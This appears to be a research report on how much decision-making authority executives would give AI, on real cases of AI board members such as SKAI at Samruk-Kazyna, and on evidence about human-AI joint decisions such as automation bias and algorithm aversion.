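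The average also doesn't show how much managers disagree. Haesevoets and colleagues identified four classes of managers, who reacted differently as the balance between people and machine changed. An average can describe any of these classes poorly. For example, the average is 30% whether ten managers would each give AI 30% of a decision or three would give it everything and seven nothing. A company planning to share decisions between managers and AI would want to know which kind of managers it has.

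Two later studies using the same slider found higher weights for AI. In *Trust and AI weight* (2025), researchers at Jinan University in China asked 111 business students about hiring decisions and 210 about performance reviews. Most had managerial jobs. On average, they gave AI 42% of the weight in hiring and 49% in performance reviews. Those who trusted AI more gave it more weight, and managers gave it more than ordinary employees did.

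The instructions may have caused part of the apparent shift towards AI since 2021. Before moving the slider, participants read a worked example in which the manager and the AI each had 50% of the decision. People often stay close to the first number they see, and both averages were fairly near 50%. The participants also all came from classes at one business school and took part for course credit.

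The wider public seems to have similar preferences. Gillespie and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for the University of Queensland and KPMG. Most preferred some AI involvement in managerial decisions to people deciding alone, provided that people had at least as much say as the AI. Most respondents would be subject to such decisions rather than make them, so managers probably have reasons beyond protecting their own jobs for wanting to keep the larger share of the decision.

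### What a 30% weight would do

An AI with a 30% weight in a board's decisions can have no power or more power than any director, depending on the rule that turns weights into a decision.

*Trust and AI weight* used a weighted average of scores, in a scenario adapted from Haesevoets and colleagues. If a manager gives two job applicants, Anna and Ben, 80 and 74 out of 100, an AI with a 30% weight changes the result only if it scores Ben more than 14 points above Anna, because 0.7 × 6 = 0.3 × 14. The AI therefore decides cases in which the manager's scores are close or its own are far apart. If the manager gives everyone between 70 and 80 while the AI uses the whole range from 0 to 100, the AI will decide far more often than one would expect from a 30% weight.

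In a yes-or-no decision where the side with more than half the weight wins, a lone manager with 70% of the weight always wins. The AI formally shares in the decision but can affect it only by persuading the manager.

The result is very different when several people divide the 70%. Suppose seven directors have 10% each, the AI has 30%, and a motion again needs more than half of the weight. The motion then needs at least three directors' votes if the AI is in favour, and at least six if the AI is against. The AI's vote therefore decides the outcome whenever three, four or five directors vote yes. If each director independently votes yes with probability 0.5, the chance of that is (35 + 35 + 21) / 128, or 71%.

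A manager might also understand 30% as a share of the decisions, with the AI deciding the smallest 30% of purchases alone and people deciding the rest. The AI would then have full autonomy over some decisions and none over others. A company that adopted "70/30" because managers find it acceptable would still have to choose among these rules, and managers who accept one might well reject another.

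### Preferences for ten years ahead

Managers are much more open to AI deciding if the date is far enough away. In early 2022 the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), a German research institute, interviewed 500 senior managers by telephone. They were responsible for marketing or business strategy at large listed companies in the US and Europe that sell to consumers. Hesel, Buder and Unfried (2022), in *The Next Frontier in Intelligent Augmentation*, reported which of five roles AI had in their companies' strategic decisions, and which role they would ideally give it in ten years:

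| Role | What the AI does | In 2022 | Preferred in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | Nothing | 14% | 0.4% |
| Assistant | Performs tasks that people initiate and control | 50% | 20% |
| Collaborator | Controls parts of the process, while people manage the whole | 26% | 46% |
| Project manager | Controls the process and makes decisions, while people oversee it and intervene in case of problems | 9% | 30% |
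| Manager | Decides without any human involvement | 1% | 3% |

About two-thirds of the managers want to stay "in the driver's seat", but Hesel and colleagues draw that conclusion about managers in general. The other third chose "project manager" or "manager" as the AI's role, and this report classes both as full autonomy. "Collaborator" is probably a joint role, although its definition leaves unclear whether the parts the AI controls include any of the final choice.

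A third is far more than the 7% in Capgemini's survey who expect AI mainly to make decisions, even with supervision. But the NIM managers described their ideal for about 2032, while the Capgemini executives forecast what would happen from 2026 to 2028. Someone can want AI to run strategic decisions eventually without expecting it to do so at their company by 2028.

The figures on current use are harder to reconcile. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 10% of the NIM managers said AI already controlled strategic decisions at their company. In 2025, when much better AI was available, only 1% of the executives Capgemini surveyed said AI's main role was making even semi-autonomous strategic decisions. Companies are unlikely to have reduced AI's control that much in three years. Many of the NIM managers worked in marketing, where software had long chosen which advertisements to show and what to recommend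 to customers, and some probably counted such systems. The Capgemini executives were describing their own decisions, such as those on acquisitions.

### The "250%" rise in AI's authority

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,102 people in 116 countries, conducted in spring 2025 by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group. Of the respondents, 10% agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 35% expected this to be true in three years. The share who agreed that AI systems work independently of humans was 14% for now and 39% for three years ahead.

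Ransbotham and colleagues correctly describe the first change, from 10% to 35% of respondents, as 250% growth. BCG's (2025) press release said that "250% more respondents" expected AI to have *greater* decision-making authority within three years. About two-thirds of respondents did not agree that AI would have decision-making authority even three years later, though a reader of the press release could easily picture an overwhelming majority who did.

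The statement also covered decisions of any importance, so an AI that approves refunds of up to $50 would count as having decision-making authority. Chandra Kapireddy, formerly head of generative AI at Truist Bank, told the researchers that in financial services a person was involved in every customer-facing use of AI that affected decisions. Another leader described taking people out of the process for some low-risk uses. If respondents were thinking of authority over low-risk decisions, the 35% is compatible with Capgemini's 1%.

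### What SAP's 44% means

SAP sells business software, including AI tools. It paid for a survey of 300 top executives at American companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, which Wakefield Research carried out from 9 to 20 December 2024. The best-known result is that 44% would let AI override a decision they had planned to make. SAP and its staff have worded this in ways that do not mean the same thing:

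- In SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), the executives themselves would override their planned decision "based on AI insights".
- In an infographic on the same survey, SAP's *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), they would trust generative AI "to override" the decision.
- Coyle, in *AI's rise to the C-suite*, wrote that they would "allow" generative AI to override it. Jared Coyle is SAP's chief AI officer for the Americas.

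In the first version, the AI is an adviser whose advice changes an executive's mind. On that reading, 44% is surprisingly low, because the remaining executives would not commit to changing a plan no matter what the AI found. In the other two versions, the AI can block or replace the executive's decision, so it would have at least a veto. Anyone who quotes the 44% as evidence of delegation is relying on the second or third version.

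SAP also found that 38% would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf, which is much clearer evidence of openness to full autonomy. But "business decisions" could mean anything from ordering stationery to selling a division. Coyle told Lazarus (2025), in *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice*, that most leaders keep a human in the loop for key strategic decisions.

The sample of 300 is also small. SAP gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but that would require about 1,000 respondents. With 300, the margin is about 5.7 points even if the sample was random, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 50%, compared with the reported 44%.

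Shein (2025) reports in *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?* that 85% of board members in the SAP survey favoured AI-driven advice, compared with 58% of executives who did not sit on a board. This result concerns advice, so it is consistent with the Norwegian directors' low comfort with AI decision-makers.

### What Dataiku's 94% means

In January and February 2025, the polling company Harris Poll surveyed 504 chief executives for Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI systems. The chief executives were in the US, the UK, France and Germany, and all worked at companies with revenues above about $500 million. Dataiku (2025) reported that 94% thought an AI agent could give "equal or better counsel" on business decisions compared with a human director.

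*The High-Stakes Reality of Leading With AI*, Muehmel's post on Dataiku's own blog, shortened this to "better counsel". Dropping "equal" makes the claim much stronger, because the 94% includes any chief executive who thinks AI is exactly as useful as a director. In both versions, the question measures confidence in AI as an adviser and concerns what AI *could* do. It doesn't specify which director, so some chief executives may have compared the AI with their least helpful one.

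Dataiku also found that 89% thought AI could develop an equal or better strategic plan than "one or more" of their executives, from vice-president upwards. This is also a low bar. Companies of the size surveyed may have dozens of vice-presidents, so a chief executive could agree and still think AI plans worse than nearly all of them. Fortune (2025) quoted a version from the survey report in which AI could produce a "better" plan than "a member" of the leadership team, which again omits the qualification.

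Dataiku repeated the survey in February and March 2026 with 900 chief executives. The share who thought AI could advise as well as or better than a board member fell from 94% to 83%, and the figure for strategic plans fell from 89% to 76%. Dataiku sees this as growing realism. That may be right, but the new survey also added the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. If those countries supplied half the sample, the first share could have stayed at 94% in the original four countries and averaged 72% in the new ones.

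The 2026 edition also has better evidence on delegation. In Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 51% of chief executives required human approval for business-critical decisions, and 34% would not allow AI to make decisions without it. Dataiku's descriptions don't make clear whether these were two answers to one question or answers to separate questions. If it was one question, about 85% insisted on approval for at least the most important decisions. If the questions were separate, nearly half did not report requiring approval even for business-critical decisions, which would be surprising. About 80% also said they question or challenge AI's outputs.

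### Why the surveys seem to disagree

| Source | Who answered | What they considered | Time frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini Research Institute | 500 top executives | AI's main role in their own strategic decisions | One to three years | 1% autonomous decisions, 6% semi-autonomous |
| Hesel and colleagues | 500 senior managers | AI's ideal role in their company's strategic decisions | Ten years | 33% AI decides, mostly with human oversight |
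| Ransbotham and colleagues | 2,102 people in many industries | Whether AI systems have decision-making authority | Three years | 35% agree |
| SAP | 300 US executives | Trusting AI to make business decisions for them | None given | 38% |
| Dataiku | 900 chief executives | Whether AI's counsel could match or beat a board member's | None given | 83% |

The last row concerns advice, so it does not conflict with the others. Among the rest, the type of decision probably matters most. The result is lowest where the survey asked executives about their own major strategic choices, and above 30% where the question covered business decisions or AI authority in general. The NIM survey is an exception because it also covered strategy but had a higher result, most likely due to its ten-year horizon.

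The surveys also differ in whose power is at stake. The chief executives Dataiku surveyed were comparing AI with directors and subordinates, while Capgemini's respondents were considering their own decisions. Chief executives were among the Capgemini respondents who trusted AI least. People find it easier to believe that AI could do a colleague's job than their own, particularly when that colleague is a director who can dismiss them.

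Executives' comfort with disclosing their use of AI also depends on the audience. Dataiku found that 94% of chief executives would be comfortable telling their board that AI had influenced a strategic recommendation. Capgemini Research Institute described executives as uncomfortable disclosing their use of AI, but largely to people outside the company. Of those who preferred not to discuss it publicly, 72% feared damage to their reputation if an AI-influenced decision went wrong.

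Sponsorship explains less of the gap than it first appears to. SAP and Dataiku both gain if executives think their peers already trust AI, but Capgemini and BCG also earn money from AI projects, and Capgemini reported the lowest figure for autonomy. The sponsors' influence is clearer in their choice of questions and descriptions of the answers. SAP moved from advice that changes an executive's mind to an AI that overrides the executive, Dataiku's blog dropped the word "equal", and BCG turned 35% into "250% more". No one seems to have randomly assigned different wordings to similar executives, so how much of the gap each cause explains is unknown.

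## What powers have companies given AI in the boardroom so far?

Companies that bring AI into the boardroom have mostly made it an adviser or a non-voting observer. A few have announced an AI with a vote or an executive title, but the AI usually had less power than announced, or the company never explained what power it had. The best-documented case is SKAI, which Kazakhstan's government put on the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund in 2025. The fund calls SKAI a voting member but has not shown that SKAI's vote ever changed a decision.

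| AI | Organisation | Announced role | Power that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company (IHC), 2024 | Board observer | Advice, without a vote |
| Ain | MGX | Adviser without a vote | Advice |
| Ada | General Atlantic | Place on the investment committee | Advice |
| Unnamed agent | Lloyds Banking Group, 2026 | Support for board work | Help with agendas and analysis |
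| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, 2014 | Board member with a vote | Advice, and possibly a veto |
| Alicia T | Tieto, 2016 | Voting member of a unit's leadership team | Unclear |
| Tang Yu | NetDragon, 2022 | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | Support for decisions, with any authority of its own unclear |
| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, 2025 | Independent director with a vote | Advice, and a vote of uncertain legal effect |

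### Advisers and observers

IHC, an investment group listed in Abu Dhabi, created a board observer position for Aiden Insight, which was built by the technology company G42. Ospanov (2025) writes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Aiden follows the discussion live, identifies its main themes, and offers analysis and recommendations. IHC's announcement matched Aiden's actual power, because IHC never claimed that Aiden could vote.

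Aiden may still have more influence than an ordinary briefing paper. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the minutes formally record its contributions. If Aiden warns against an acquisition and the directors go ahead anyway, the minutes will show that they ignored the warning. Some directors might therefore follow the AI to protect themselves, even if they think it is wrong. INSEAD Knowledge also says that AI struggles with nuance, cannot argue for its recommendations and often avoids contentious debates. Current models can argue for a recommendation, so that part of the criticism is outdated.

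MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, has a similar adviser called Ain. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Birchall, citing *The Times*, reports that directors and executives use it to plan agendas, prepare analysis before high-level meetings and help reduce human bias. This role is advisory, but planning agendas carries some power because boards rarely decide matters that aren't on the agenda.

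Other boards use AI as an adviser without giving it a name or a position. A Dutch chair interviewed by INSEAD Knowledge had Claude 3.7 Sonnet re-examine four of the board's conclusions. It confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth in more depth. An Austrian chair had a language model simulate scenarios for an acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. Birchall reports that a director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions asks AI to argue against every deal. These uses may affect decisions at least as much as a formal AI observer does.

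The investment firm General Atlantic has an AI called Ada on its investment committee, and it reportedly agrees with the human team 80–90% of the time. This rate doesn't establish whether Ada judges deals well, because an AI with no judgment could match it. If the committee approved 90% of the deals that reached it, because weaker ones had already dropped out, an AI that approved everything would agree with the committee 90% of the time. One that approved 90% of deals at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

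### Votes and titles before SKAI

In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL would have a full vote on investments. VITAL turned out to be only an observer. It analysed data on life-science companies, and INSEAD Knowledge calls it "really just a faster data analyst" whose recommendations human directors weighed.

VITAL may nevertheless have had considerable power. The directors reportedly agreed to make no investment that VITAL did not support, a rule that mattered more than the vote the press focused on. If the rule bound them, VITAL had a veto and the decisions were joint, even though it had no legal vote. If they could drop the rule whenever they disagreed with VITAL, it remained an adviser.

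In 2016, Tieto, a Finnish IT services company, appointed an AI system called Alicia T to the leadership team of a new data business unit. It announced that Alicia T would be a full member with a vote. A unit's leadership team is several levels below a company's board, although later accounts sometimes list Alicia T among AI board members. The head of a unit can often overrule the team, so a vote there may be little more than a recorded opinion. Tieto does not appear to have published any decision that Alicia T's vote settled.

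In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese company that makes games and education software, named Tang Yu, an AI it described as a virtual humanoid robot, rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The announcement described faster workflows, risk management and an analytical tool to support decisions in daily operations, rather than the authority over staff, spending and contracts that a human chief executive has. Tang Yu may have had full autonomy over some routine approvals, but the announcement didn't specify any decisions it could make alone. The listed parent company kept its human leadership.

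### SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna is a state holding company with assets of $96 billion. It controls businesses that include oil and gas, uranium, railways and the electricity grid (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. A vote on this board could therefore matter much more than a vote on the board of a venture capital firm.

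#### The appointment

The government removed one director from Samruk-Kazyna's board on 25 September 2025, leaving six people, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board the next day. The fund presented SKAI to Kazakhstan's president at a technology forum in Astana and announced it on 2 October.

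Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together", which fairly describes a joint decision. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that SKAI would be able to vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

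SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and analyses regulations, the fund's own records and board decisions going back to 2008. It runs on a closed system at Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio, so the data stays in Kazakhstan. Fergana News noted that little else was known about it.

Apart from any legal question, SKAI's independence is doubtful. An independent director is supposed to give the board a view that does not come from management, but SKAI learned from the fund's own documents and runs on the computers of a company the fund controls. One board chair asked INSEAD Knowledge's researchers how an AI could make a board more independent of management if it had learned only from management's data. SKAI also uses regulations and other outside material, but the chair's question still applies to much of its information about the fund.

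#### What SKAI did at its meetings

*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), an account by the prime minister's office, describes SKAI's first board meeting, held in late 2025 to review the fund's first nine months of the year. SKAI supplied figures on purchases from domestic producers, which had risen 75% to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the fund would greatly exceed its plan for the year. The office calls SKAI a voting member but does not describe any vote.

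The fund reportedly signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. One of these figures looks wrong, because the fund would have signed fewer contracts than it had producers in the earlier period. This could be a typing error in the press release rather than a mistake by SKAI, but the government published the figure as part of SKAI's contribution.

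Birchall quotes Zhakupov, the chief executive, as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, which goes further than the official account. Both accounts can be true, since press releases seldom list votes. But neither mentions a disagreement, and if the directors were unanimous, SKAI's votes show little about its power.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its annual report for 2025, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined. The fund attributes directors' absences to "objective reasons" but doesn't explain why SKAI, which is software, missed a meeting. The same document describes an advisory role for AI, in which it processes information, analyses data and prepares recommendations to support the board's decisions.

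#### Does SKAI's vote count?

SKAI's vote probably counts formally, but nobody outside the fund can confirm this. The board decides by simple majority, and the annual report does not explain whether SKAI's vote has the same effect as a person's.

The best evidence of SKAI's status is that the fund includes it as a full member when counting the board. After another director joined on 20 December 2025, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) put the board at "eight people". Only seven of them were human, so the eighth must have been SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, also gives eight members and lists SKAI among them. The fund could still record SKAI's vote without letting it change the result, and it has not published a tally that would show whether the vote counts.

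If the vote does count, its effect depends on how many people sit on the board. From 26 September to 20 December there were six people and SKAI, so SKAI would have decided any vote on which the people split 3–3. Seven people cannot tie if everyone votes, so SKAI's vote then matters only when they favour a motion by 4 to 3. If SKAI votes no, the result is 4–4, and the motion fails unless the chair has a casting vote.

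Such close votes are probably rare at Samruk-Kazyna. If each of the seven people voted yes independently with probability 0.8, they would split 4–3 in favour about 11% of the time. But the prime minister chairs the board and the government can remove any of the seven, so they have good reasons not to vote against the chair.

Whoever operates SKAI may also control its vote. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, in which members send in ballots instead of gathering. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, and Ospanov points out that people must upload its documents, configure its participation or sign for it. If SKAI recommends a decision and an employee only copies it onto the ballot, the AI still determines the vote. But an employee who chooses the documents and words the question can influence the answer. If that employee works for the chief executive, who already has a vote,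 the AI could give management a second vote.

#### The regulator's objection and the risk to decisions

Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers SKAI's appointment a breach of national law. The likely reason is that the country's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. Many other countries have similar rules.

In a reply to an association of minority shareholders, the fund defended SKAI's election by citing the separate law that governs Samruk-Kazyna. Under that law, the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. The government is the sole shareholder, and it elected SKAI. Ospanov, of the law firm Unicase, answers that this provision determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. The fund's own law also applies the general company law wherever it doesn't set a different rule,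 and it sets none on eligibility. Ospanov's argument is stronger, because the fund's reading would seem to let the government elect anything, including another company.

A flaw in SKAI's appointment could affect decisions it took part in. According to Ospanov, a director who missed the meeting or voted against a decision can challenge it in court if the board broke the rules on procedure. A shareholder can also challenge an unlawful decision that harms the shareholder's or the company's interests. In an absentee vote, an employee who signs SKAI's ballot might be doing SKAI's work for it, and directors may not delegate their work. An absentee decision also needs enough valid ballots to form a quorum, and it is unclear whether SKAI's ballot is valid.

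If the board approved a large bond issue by absentee vote and a court later annulled the approval, investors who bought the bonds could lose money because of a defect they didn't cause. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund's group to consider asking for written promises of compensation, and advises buyers of its securities to seek confirmation that such decisions are lawful.

A challenge under these rules seems unlikely, however. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and a director who sued would be challenging a decision of a board chaired by the prime minister. The risk would grow if relations among the directors and the government broke down. A company with thousands of shareholders would lack this protection, because any of them might sue after losing money on a decision.

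#### From independent director to pilot

Descriptions of SKAI's role became more modest within a year. The fund first told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. Its later sustainability report counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft document that the state railway company filed in June 2026 for a share listing in Hong Kong, describes SKAI as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis" to improve transparency and decision-making, and that description does not mention a vote.

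Companies have to word a prospectus more carefully than a press release, because investors can sue over misleading statements. The description does not mention a vote, but this does not show that the government took SKAI's vote away. The word "pilot" suggests an experiment that the government could end without admitting that the appointment was a mistake.

SKAI has since become harder to track. *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), the prime minister's office's account of an August board meeting, does not mention it. The fund also now uses the name SKAI for a wider set of AI assistants in areas such as human resources and industrial safety, so a reference to "SKAI" may not mean the board member.

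The fund's leadership has changed too. Smolina reports that Kazakhstan's security service detained Zhakupov on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December the government appointed a new chief executive, and the president called for wide reforms. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the president criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors" but also wanted the fund to lead in adopting new technology. Either view could affect SKAI's future. SKAI has lost its main public supporter inside the fund, and the government has a month to prepare its reform proposals.

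### The 2015 forecast

In 2015 the World Economic Forum published *Deep Shift*, a survey of about 800 executives and experts, mostly from the technology industry. About 45% expected the first AI to join a corporate board by 2025. SKAI joined Samruk-Kazyna's board three months before the end of 2025, so the forecast looks accurate.

Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as being on a board. If an announcement is enough, VITAL met the test in 2014, before the Forum published the survey. If the AI must be a listed member of a major organisation's board, SKAI met it just in time. If its membership must also be lawful and its vote must count, no publicly documented case clearly qualifies. Board recruiter Mark Freebairn told Birchall about a few boards with voting bots but did not name the boards.

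The question was also about the first AI on any board, not how common AI directors would be, so one unusual company was enough to make the forecast correct. A small majority of the respondents did not expect even one AI director by 2025, and ten years after the survey, AI directors are still extremely rare.

### Evidence of better decisions

None of these organisations appears to have published a comparison of its decisions with and without the AI, though some have offered weaker evidence. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the managing partner of Deep Knowledge Ventures, credited VITAL in 2017 with saving the firm from overhyped investments that would have ruined it. Software that screens out bad companies could plausibly have this effect. But Kaminskiy had promoted VITAL himself, and nobody else can check his claim without a list of the rejected companies and what later happened to them.

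The financial results of a company with an AI director or executive are also poor evidence of the AI's effect. In January–July 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's revenue was 5% above target and its net profit 4% above. SKAI was on the board throughout, but Smolina notes that the financial performance of the companies the fund owns depends heavily on government-regulated prices and the cost of government programmes. The effect of a single adviser or vote would be very hard to detect among such influences. The fund evaluates its board, but its 2025 evaluation covered 2024, before SKAI arrived, and was a self-assessment by questionnaire.

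Agreement between an AI and the board can be misleading in another way. A Finnish chair told INSEAD Knowledge's researchers that ChatGPT had reviewed the results of a two-day strategy retreat and made recommendations that mirrored the board's own, which made the board more confident in its plans. But if the AI had read the board's reasoning first, it may have just repeated that reasoning. A board would learn more by giving the AI the same information as the directors and asking for its recommendations before the retreat.

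Companies could test their AI by recording its recommendation before the directors discuss a decision, then checking years later which was right when they disagreed. IHC's minutes already include Aiden's contributions, so it has a head start. But progress would be slow. If Ada's recommendations match those of General Atlantic's team 80–90% of the time, a committee that considered 50 deals a year would have only five to ten disagreements a year to learn from. The firm would have turned down some of those deals, so it would also need to track the performance of companies it never bought.

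## Do people decide better with AI advice or when they share the decision?

People usually decide better with AI advice than without it, but on average they do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In nearly all the experiments behind these findings, the AI advised and a person decided, so there is little evidence on whether sharing the decision works better.

### People with AI against people or AI alone

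Researchers call it "augmentation" when managers decide better with AI than without it. "Synergy" is harder to achieve, because managers using AI must also decide better than the AI alone. When managers using AI decide better than managers alone but worse than the AI alone, the company would have made better decisions by leaving the managers out.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of earlier systems, combined 370 effect sizes, or measured differences in performance, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two groups' average results by the typical spread within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people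 with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

The shortfall was 0.27 in decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combinations were 0.19 ahead. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Approving or rejecting an acquisition is a decision task, while drafting the strategy behind it is closer to a creation task. AI may therefore help more with preparing proposals than with voting on them.

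The relative ability of people and the AI mattered even more. Together they beat either one alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by an effect size of 0.35.

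It is unclear whether the shortfall has grown since 2024, because the margins of error overlap, and it drops to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to appear, so most of the AI in it is probably weaker than what companies use now.

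Both reviews probably overstate the shortfall a little, because they compare the combination with whichever of the person or the AI turned out to score higher. If the two are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the combination is then compared with that lucky score. A company choosing in advance may also not know which is better.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

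A person who has the final say can make a combination worse than the AI alone only by rejecting good advice more often than bad. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review describes experiments that used the same procedure and equally accurate AI for different tasks, with opposite results:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
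| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

People judging hotel reviews would have scored 73% if they had copied the AI every time. Using their own judgment lowered their score by four points, as would happen if they corrected 6 of the AI's mistakes and changed 10 of its right answers to wrong ones in every 100 reviews. In the bird task, people corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If so, directors will have the most trouble spotting an AI's mistakes in the industries they know least, where they may also be most likely to want its advice.

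Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and it can make a person working with AI decide worse than they would alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on the two kinds of error it leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a board buys a company that the AI overvalued. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an AI summary of the board papers leaves out a lawsuit. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary prompts a director to ask about what is missing.

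Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes experiments on automation bias by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with more than 1,300 participants. Participants worked on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people who had no AI, those who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half its answers were wrong.

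With those figures, even an AI that was right only 40% of the time would slightly improve average accuracy, because 0.4 × 25 is a little more than 0.6 × 15. So people can benefit from AI on average while accepting many of its mistakes. But average accuracy is a poor guide when some mistakes do much more harm than others. In *Human and Machine*, a theoretical paper on people with limited attention, accurate machine input always improves a person's overall accuracy but can make some errors, such as false positives, more common. For a board considering acquisitions, a false positive means buying a bad company, which could be far more expensive than missing a good one.

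People can answer less accurately with AI advice than without it if the advice is bad enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. Accuracy was 27% without the AI and 9% with it. Access to the AI also cut people's willingness to admit that they didn't know, from 44% to 3%. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%.

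Automation bias also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A company may therefore encourage directors to follow an AI's recommendation if it makes them write a justification only when they depart from it.

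#### How common is undue rejection?

Researchers call the undue rejection of a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both this and the opposite tendency in one task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, an estimated 18% of the public sample and 8% of the cadets followed it. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may the timing, because they took the test three years after the public sample.

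Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. This figure is almost certainly too high, because the AI was right in about half the trials and participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. Judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include those in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer. If so, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer was counted as rejecting its advice, and the true rate could be far lower.

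Broader evidence suggests that people reject AI selectively. The National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI when they both think it is more capable than a person and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Directors might therefore accept an AI's currency forecast but dismiss its advice on choosing the next chief executive, even if it were equally good at both.

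#### Reducing both errors

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. A board could have each director write down a provisional view before opening the AI's recommendation. Directors attached to their first view might then reject good advice more often, so the company would need to watch for that as well as over-reliance.

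Explanations from the AI have mixed effects. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference, but the 2026 update found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. So an explanation that points to a clause on page 140 of a contract should help directors more than a fluent argument about where a market is heading.

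### Executives and Nvidia's share price

The experiment with participants most like directors compared AI advice with discussion among colleagues. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in one month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT on their own or to discuss the share in small groups without AI. Everyone then made a second forecast.

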